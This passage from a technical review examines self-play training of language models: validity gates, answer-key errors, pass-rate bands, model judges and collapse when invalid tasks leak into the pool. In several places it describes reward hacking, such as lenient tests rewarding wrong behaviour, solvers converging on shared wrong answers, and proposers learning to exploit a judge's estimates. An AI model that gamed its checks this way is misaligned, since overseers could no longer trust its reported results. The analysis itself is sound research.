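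The answer key is reliable only if the document is correct and the proposer reads it correctly. SPICE's passages come from the web, and a page can give the wrong opening date for a railway station. If a passage says that parliament approved a line in 1862 and the first train ran in 1865, a proposer that misreads it may give 1862 as the year the station opened. Searching the passage for the answer key would not reveal the mistake, because both dates are in the text.

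The passage offers less support for the answers as the questions become harder. Liu and colleagues show two questions that the proposer wrote from the same passage about the solar system. At step 50, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, and the answer key, 3,475 km, was in the text. At step 480, it wrote the alien-moon question discussed earlier. No web page gives the distance from an imaginary planet to its star, so the proposer had to work out the answer or at least judge which option fitted.

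This change follows from the proposer's prompt, which tells it to avoid directly stated facts, require several steps of reasoning and consider "what if" scenarios. The answer key is then a conclusion that a model drew from the passage, and a 4-billion-parameter model draws some wrong ones. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, a five-step derivation will produce a wrong key about one time in ten, even if the document contains no errors.

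Questions can also lose their meaning when the passage is removed. "What was the period of the longer pendulum?" has a clear answer only alongside a report of the experiment. The proposer's prompt includes instructions to avoid phrases such as "according to the text" and to look for other interpretations of a free-form question, but no separate check enforces them. The proposer would get almost no reward for the pendulum question in free form, because the solver would nearly always miss. With four options, the solver would sometimes guess correctly, which would give the proposer most of the reward.

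Marking adds another source of error. During training, SPICE's marking program accepts equivalent mathematical expressions but requires an exact match for words. If the answer key is "gradient descent" and the solver answers "steepest descent", a common name for the same method, the attempt is marked wrong and the question looks harder than it is.

SPICE checks only format and parsing, so none of these faults makes a question invalid. The paper and its appendices contain no audit or estimate of how many answer keys are correct. Without a figure to compare with the estimate for R-Zero's keys, the paper offers no direct evidence that SPICE's are more accurate, though that is plausible.

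The appendices don't report any search for benchmark problems in the documents either. Competition problems and their solutions are common on mathematical web pages. If the proposer received a page with a worked AMC problem, it could turn that problem into a training task with the correct answer. Some of the gains from mathematical documents might then come from training on benchmark problems.

Even without such overlap, a document may contain little that is new to the solver. Both of SPICE's sources derive from collections assembled to train language models. Hiding the passage from the solver doesn't remove anything the model learned from it or from similar pages during training. The documents can still lead to questions on subjects that the proposer would not otherwise cover, which may be a large part of their value.

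### Whether a fixed corpus runs out

Liu and colleagues describe their documents as a "near-inexhaustible" source. An obvious objection is that 20,000 documents are a finite amount of material. In the notation of the previous section, let *C* be the corpus and *Z*₀ the starting weights. If every later round uses only the corpus, the current weights and unrelated random numbers, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*₀) + *I*(*X*; *C* | *Z*₀)

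for every round *t*. The corpus's contribution counts once, however often the proposer rereads the documents. A fixed corpus raises the limit on what the loop can know but doesn't remove it.

Neither system came close to settling the objection. Liu and colleagues say that SPICE used each document about two or three times, but their printed algorithm draws 128 documents in each of 640 iterations, which would mean about four uses per document. The two solar-system questions show that one passage can support tasks of very different difficulty, so reusing a document isn't necessarily wasteful. SPADE's main run used only 1,513 of its 15,000 documents, according to Liu and colleagues, and it was still producing new games at the end.

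The corpus could also be much larger. At the maximum passage length, SPICE's 20,000 documents contain about 120 million tokens, while Nemotron-CC-Math alone has about 133 billion. But a model would run short of useful questions long before it ran short of documents, because many documents repeat the same methods. Once the solver has mastered a method, another thousand passages about it add little except new names and numbers.

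SPICE and SPADE both sample passages at random, so they spend as much effort on subjects the solver has mastered as on those where it is weak. A more selective system could choose documents based on what the solver gets wrong. For example, if the solver keeps failing at problems that require counting overlapping groups, the system could fetch pages that explain how to count them.

If a system returns only to passages where the solver failed, its search will concentrate more on faulty documents and misread passages as the solver improves. Suppose that 5% of passages lead to wrong answer keys, which the solver never matches, and that the solver also fails on 20% of the sound questions. Wrong keys will then make up about 21% of the material the system returns to. Once the solver fails on only 5% of the sound questions, they will make up about half.

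Failures on real problems with trusted answers are a safer guide for choosing documents, because a faulty passage can't cause them. GASP picks its goalposts from such failures, but it relies on the proposer to write the easier tasks and doesn't look for documents that teach the missing method. A system that did both would need one set of real problems for choosing documents and a separate set for the final test, since searching for pages about the test problems may well turn up their solutions.

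## What checks on proposed tasks can guarantee

SPICE accepts any question that has the right format and that a program can parse. Before adding a task to the training data, other systems also run its code, require a worked solution, or have a model attempt the question with access to the evidence.

The first four checks in the table rely on a computer carrying out fixed instructions. The last three rely on a language model's behavior, so they cover more subjects but give less certainty.

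| Check | What it certifies | Degenerate tasks that still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing | The required parts are present | All kinds |
| Running the code twice | The program ran on this input and gave the same output both times | Trivial, padded, leaked and memorised tasks |
| Proof checking | A proved theorem follows from its premises | Trivial theorems, chains of "or", contradictory premises |
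| Demonstrated solution and failure cases | The proposer's solution passes the task's own test, and the listed failures do not | Easy tasks, requests with missing information |
| Answering from evidence | A model that sees the proposer's sources reaches the intended answer | Leaked answers, questions with several right answers, simple lookups |
| Pass-rate band | The current solver's attempts are divided | Ambiguous, wrongly keyed, guessable and padded tasks |
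| Model judge | A model approved the task under written instructions | Anything the model misjudges or the instructions omit |

### Running a program twice

Absolute Zero admits a program only if it runs without error, avoids certain modules and returns the same output on two runs. The ban on modules protects the computer more than the training. The second run is meant to catch programs whose output varies, because they have no single answer.

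Two runs can't establish that a program's output never varies. For example, if a program stores the words "red" and "blue" in a Python set, which is unordered, their order may change each time Python starts. A program that returns the first word would give the same output twice, and so pass the check, in about half of all tests. If it passes, the solver can only guess, and the proposer earns a reward of about 0.5 for a task with nothing to learn. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save compute. With ten runs, this program would pass about once in 500 tests.

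The checks can also accept a task that gives away its answer. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the proposer's message in write-the-program tasks, so the message could spell out the program line by line. They removed comments from the programs the model wrote before training began, but not from those it wrote later.

### What an accepted proof establishes

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, places Lean in the same class as unit tests, since both run the response. But an accepted proof gives much stronger assurance because it covers every case in the theorem, whereas a program can pass five tests and fail on a sixth input.

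In self-play, a new conjecture is guaranteed to be true only once someone has proved it. Eight failed attempts don't show whether it is false or merely hard to prove.

A proved theorem can still be worthless as an exercise. "Every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" has a valid proof because no such number exists. Lean would also accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and it accepted the chains of "or" that Bailey and colleagues had to penalise with a separate judge. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original English problem.

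### Making the proposer solve its own task

Another way to rule out impossible tasks is to have the proposer do them first. In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, one agent acts in an environment and a second agent tries to reach the same end state. The first agent's actions prove that the state is reachable, and its reward encourages it to act in ways that are hard to imitate.

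A request in ordinary language doesn't come with an end state to copy, so the proposer also has to write a test of success. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), each task has four parts: an instruction, a test written as code, an example solution and three examples of failure. For example, the instruction might be to exchange a blue shirt for a green one. The test would then check the shop's database afterwards, the solution would make the exchange, and one failure would return the shirt for a refund. The gate admits the task only if the solution passes the test and all three failure examples fail it.

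In a simulated shop, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the proposer, 47.7% of the proposals had a test that ran, 9.5% also had a solution that passed it, and 5.2% met all the gate's conditions. For each version of the gate, one of the researchers then read 50 attempts at the admitted tasks to check whether the rewards were correct.

Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist. But it increased the number of attempts that earned a reward without fulfilling the request. A test that accepts everything will accept any example solution, so the requirement favours lenient tests. Suppose 5% of the tests accept everything, and the proposer's solution passes a proper test 15% of the time. Tests that accept everything will then make up 26% of those that meet the requirement.

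The failure cases rule out a test that accepts everything, because it would accept them too. With these cases included, Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 50 attempts was wrongly rewarded, although a true rate of up to about 6% could also produce that result.

The most common remaining fault was missing information. For the task "Help me return one of my latest orders", the proposer's solution returns a particular order and the test checks for that order, but the solver isn't told which one it is. A demonstrated solution therefore shows only that the task can be done with the information the proposer had.

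For this system, a lenient test does more damage than an impossible task. The solver trains only on attempts that pass, so an impossible task wastes compute but adds nothing to the training data, while a lenient test adds examples of the wrong behaviour.

Training on 800 of these tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average success rate across four tool-use environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. A comparison method, in which the same model wrote the instructions and judged the attempts, reached only 12.9%. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the checks, because the comparison method's proposer did not explore the environment before writing tasks, and the web-browsing environment alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap.

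The gate also made an 8-billion-parameter proposer's tasks more similar in difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by the length of the example solution. Filtering left the spread of lengths roughly unchanged for a 70-billion-parameter proposer. A proposer that must solve its own tasks can pass on only those it can solve, which restricts a weaker model more.

### Answering with the proposer's evidence

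Search Self-play checks that a model can answer each question from the proposer's pages alone. It depends heavily on this check because it rewards the proposer with one minus the pass rate. Unlike Absolute Zero, it makes no exception for a pass rate of zero, so an unanswerable question that gets through the check earns the maximum reward.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions of the check that added zero to seven unrelated pages to the evidence. The averages before training come from their individual benchmark scores.

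| Version | General questions (3 benchmarks) | Multi-step questions (4 benchmarks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated pages | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, 1 unrelated page | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, 4 unrelated pages | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, 7 unrelated pages | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play barely improved the model without the check, but raised its score on general questions by around ten points with it. The gain on multi-step questions is less certain because the scores rise and fall as the number of unrelated pages grows. Lu and colleagues also chose the best setting, four pages, using the same benchmarks they used for their main results.

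The unrelated pages are meant to catch questions that only make sense alongside the pages the proposer read. For example, a proposer that has read five biographies can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model given only those five pages can answer, but a solver with a search engine cannot determine which people the question refers to. Adding extra biographies makes the answer less obvious during the check, too.

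Some ambiguous questions still pass. One printed example reads, in full, "Temptations singer", with Otis Williams as the answer key. The Temptations had many singers, but the proposer's pages were mostly about Williams. In two printed attempts, the solver answered David Ruffin once and Otis Williams once, and the system would treat that disagreement as a sign that the question is difficult.

The check also relies on outside resources. By default, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers from the evidence, even when the model in training has 7 billion parameters. The answer keys come from a fixed list of 50,000 answers sampled from public training sets, a restriction that *SearchMaster* (2026) criticises for preventing open-ended exploration.

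### Pass-rate bands and model judges

A pass-rate band admits a task only if the solver's success rate falls within set limits. If the answer key comes from outside the model, a nonzero success rate shows that the solver reached the right answer at least once, though possibly by guessing. When the key is instead chosen by vote, as in R-Zero, passing the band shows only that the solver's answers disagree to the desired extent.

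Chance also causes errors when tasks are filtered by a band. Suppose a band admits tasks with three to seven matches in ten attempts. It will reject about 11% of the tasks that the solver gets right half the time and admit about 7% of those that the solver gets right 90% of the time. If nine tenths of the proposals are of the easier kind and the rest are of the harder kind, the easier ones will make up over 40% of the admitted tasks.

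A model judge can look for faults that no program can detect, such as an ambiguous request, but its reliability depends on the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), model judges tend to err by accepting wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct ones written in an unexpected form.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of replacing real tests with a judge, a model that predicts whether a program would pass them. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems. Its best validation score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had only one run, and the judges marked attempts instead of vetting tasks. Still, the results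 are a reason for caution about self-play systems in which a small model judges its own proposals.

### Removing the gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a gate in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps on one of Absolute Zero's task types, predicting the output of a Python program. Their gate admitted a task only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response that could be parsed went into the training pool.

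They also varied the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. In the second case, an answer given in 12 of 16 attempts scores 0.75, whether or not it is right. The proposer's reward was always one minus the pass rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The table gives the final accuracy of each run. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on a toy language that served as a control.

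| Key for proposer's reward | Solver paid for | Gate | Python | Toy language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
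| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreement did almost as well as one rewarded for true outputs. Every run without the gate fell below 0.01, and those runs also collapsed on two other tests, finding inputs and writing programs.

Pu and colleagues give a different explanation for each kind of solver. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, its attempts settled on a shared answer unrelated to the correct one. Within about 200 steps, the difference between its agreement reward and its true accuracy was close to 1, the maximum. When the solver was rewarded for true outputs, the pool filled with programs whose outputs depended on the order of elements in a set, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, which made the answer key largely meaningless.

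The second explanation accounts better for the solver failing to improve than for its accuracy falling. A meaningless reward should leave accuracy near its starting value of 0.14. For accuracy to fall below 0.01, training must have strengthened some response that is wrong on ordinary programs, and the explanation doesn't include one.

### The toy language

The toy language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, if *x* is 3 and *y* is 4, ADD(x, MUL(y, 2)) gives 11. An expression either returns one whole number or fails, as when it divides by zero. It can't return a set in random order or a decimal with an uncertain last digit.

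Without the gate, the solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy on this language, but those rewarded for agreement still collapsed. This suggests that ambiguous programs caused the first group's collapse on Python, and that rewarding agreement can cause collapse even when no program is ambiguous.

It also weakens the paper's broadest claim, that no reward is enough without the gate. In the toy language, rewarding true outputs was enough to prevent a collapse, though not to produce clear learning. Gains with the gate were also modest. Each score comes from 150 problems, so a score of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. The run that scored 0.58 without a gate therefore can't be distinguished from the run that scored 0.60 with one.

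The evidence also doesn't show that a strict gate is enough whatever the reward. Pu and colleagues tested only three of the four reward combinations with the gate on. Shafayat and colleagues found that a model rewarded for agreement collapsed on mathematics problems written by people, nearly all of which a gate for well-posed tasks would presumably have admitted. The gate may have prevented collapse in the Python runs only because of the particular task, or those runs may have ended before collapse could appear. The collapse on human-written problems came only after hundreds of steps, at a different batch size.

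### Why a better-informed proposer can do harm

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts can converge more easily, while nothing in the solver's reward steers them toward the true outputs.

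There may be a simpler cause. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong output and the other 4 are right. Rewarding agreement gives the wrong answer 0.75 and the right one 0.25, so training makes the mistake more common. A proposer judged against the true output sees a pass rate of about 0.25 and gets a reward of 0.75 for this task. A proposer judged against its own claim may well have made the same mistake, since it shares the solver's weights. In that case, its reward is only 0.25. The better-informed proposer therefore gets more reward for finding tasks on which rewarding agreement reinforces an error.

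The effect may not be general. It is a difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the toy language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, which is the opposite of what the paradox would suggest.

### Letting some invalid tasks through

Pu and colleagues then loosened the check gradually, admitting every valid task and a fixed share of the invalid ones. They did this only in the configuration that rewarded the solver for agreement and judged the proposer against its own claims.

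| Share of invalid tasks admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The solver's accuracy on its training task hardly changed when up to 20% of invalid tasks were admitted, but it had disappeared by 40%. The problem was visible earlier in the training data, where the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 with only 5% of invalid tasks admitted. A broader average over several kinds of test was slower to show it. At 40%, that average was 0.329, still slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

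In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid tasks. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate throughout. They conclude that loosening the gate doesn't help even after training has stabilised. But the run that admitted 5% from the start did much better, with a late average of 0.668. Exposure to fewer invalid tasks shouldn't do more harm, so part of the drop may be chance variation between runs. If so, the exact point between 20% and 40% at which collapse occurs is uncertain too.

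The strict gate also left the solver short of new tasks. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool. Each step produced 128 proposals, so the solver got roughly one new task per step. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly and mostly from old tasks until step 440, when it plateaued. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, not to the validity check, because admitting some invalid tasks did not enlarge the pool until training had already collapsed.

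When a gate rejects most proposals, how the system fills the rest of each batch affects the trained model's scores. Lu and colleagues compared several methods with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which averaged 22.3 on seven search benchmarks before training. Generating new questions until the batch was full raised the average to 42.4. Reusing any earlier valid question raised it to 44.4, or to 48.7 when the store of old questions was cleared every ten steps.

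These experiments show that a validity gate can determine whether self-play works at all, but not where the limit lies for other systems. Pu and colleagues used one model size and two tasks, both of which consist of predicting an output that a computer can calculate.

### When valid proposals become rare

The leak sweep fixed the share of invalid tasks that the gate admits. The share of bad data in the pool also depends on how many proposals are valid in the first place. If *v* is that share, and the gate admits a share *a* of valid tasks and *b* of invalid ones, the proportion of bad tasks among those admitted is

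*b*(1 − *v*) / [*b*(1 − *v*) + *av*].

Suppose a gate admits 95% of valid tasks and 5% of invalid ones. If 20% of proposals are valid, 1,000 proposals yield 190 valid tasks and 40 invalid ones, so 17% of the admitted tasks are invalid. If only 2% are valid, the same gate admits 19 valid tasks and 49 invalid ones, so 72% are invalid. To reduce that share to 5%, the gate would have to admit no more than about one in a thousand invalid tasks.

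The share of valid proposals can rise or fall during training. In one Search Self-play run, the share of questions that passed the evidence check rose from almost zero to about half. The early questions therefore deserve the most distrust, even though the check rejects nearly all of them.

A small change to the reward reversed this trend. Lu and colleagues normally give the proposer a reward of zero for a rejected question. When they deducted 0.1 instead, the proposer's output became more random, which led to more rejections and more deductions. Eventually the proposer produced almost no valid questions. The solver's reward kept rising because the solver was practising on a shrinking supply of old questions.

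The gate's error rates can also drift. A difficulty reward gives a high score to an ambiguous question that gets through, so training favours the kinds of invalid question that the gate tends to miss. A gate that admits 5% of invalid tasks at the start of training may admit a much higher share a few hundred steps later. Researchers would notice this only if they kept sampling the admitted tasks and checking them by some other means.

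### Comparison with errors on fixed tasks

Research on noisy marking finds that training tolerates a good deal of error. This finding does not contradict these results, because in that research the set of tasks stays the same and the errors occur when a checker marks attempts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the standard method that compares attempts within a group. Their result depends on *J*, the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. If the checker accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.5. A correct attempt then receives 0.5 more reward than a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct answers.

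If *w* is the share of wrong attempts, their simplest model gives its rate of change as

−η (*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. When *J* is positive, *w* shrinks toward zero, and errors in marking slow the learning without changing where it ends. When *J* is negative, *w* grows until every attempt is wrong. When it is zero, there is no consistent change. Training runs with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems switched from improvement to decline at about the predicted point.

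Plesner and colleagues found similar tolerance to errors in the experiment with Qwen3-8B. For each group of attempts at a problem, they reversed all the test results with a given probability. Up to a probability of 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 achieved without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% the loss was substantial. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

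Reversing all the marks in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the average training signal is 1 − 2*p* times the original, or 60% of it when *p* is 20%. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem marked wrongly once would probably be marked correctly the next time, and the errors could cancel out.

If a self-play task has a wrong answer key, the key is wrong every time the task comes up, and the checker rejects every correct attempt. *J* is negative on that task as soon as any attempt matches the key, so the solver gets steadily worse at it. If 5% of tasks have wrong keys and the checker marks the rest perfectly, the average *J* is still at least 0.90, but that high average doesn't help the solver on the 5%.

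*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar contrast between averages and individual tasks in programming. Weak test suites did not make errors more common overall when they still separated right from wrong programs on average. But close to half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on particular tasks.

In self-play, bad tasks can also affect what the proposer writes next, which doesn't happen with a fixed set of problems. Pu and colleagues use this feedback to explain why their solver collapsed when their gate admitted 40% of invalid tasks, even though the gate's *J* was still 0.6. Their result is only loosely comparable to that of Rad and colleagues, because their *J* measures how well the gate separates valid tasks from invalid ones, while Rad and colleagues measure how well a checker separates right answers from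 wrong ones. The theory for fixed tasks doesn't cover a program with no fixed output, because there is no right answer for the checker to accept.

### A task that passes every check

Suppose a proposer asks an agent to return order 80417729350164. The order exists, and the proposer's solution returns it. The test accepts this solution and rejects three plausible but wrong ones, and a model judge rates the request as clear. The solver miscopies the number in half of its attempts, so its 50% pass rate falls in the middle of any pass-rate band. All these checks give correct results, but the task mainly gives the solver practice at copying digits.

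The checks can settle whether a task is valid, in the narrow sense that each check defines, because validity in that sense depends only on the task. A check can run a program in Python or look up whether an order exists in a database. A gate can apply such a test to every proposal, and the result won't change as the solver improves.

Usefulness depends on what the solver can do after training that it couldn't do before, and on what the training is for. SOAR estimates usefulness by training a solver, but only for whole sets of questions, and the estimates are quite noisy. Novelty depends on everything the solver has already seen, but the detectors described earlier can compare a task only with a stored sample of that material.

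Checks can also only estimate difficulty, because a pass rate doesn't show why attempts fail. *SearchMaster* raises this objection for search tasks, where a success rate doesn't show whether a question needs several connected searches or one shallow lookup. A judge can read the attempts and estimate why they failed, but a proposer can learn to exploit that estimate if its reward depends on it.
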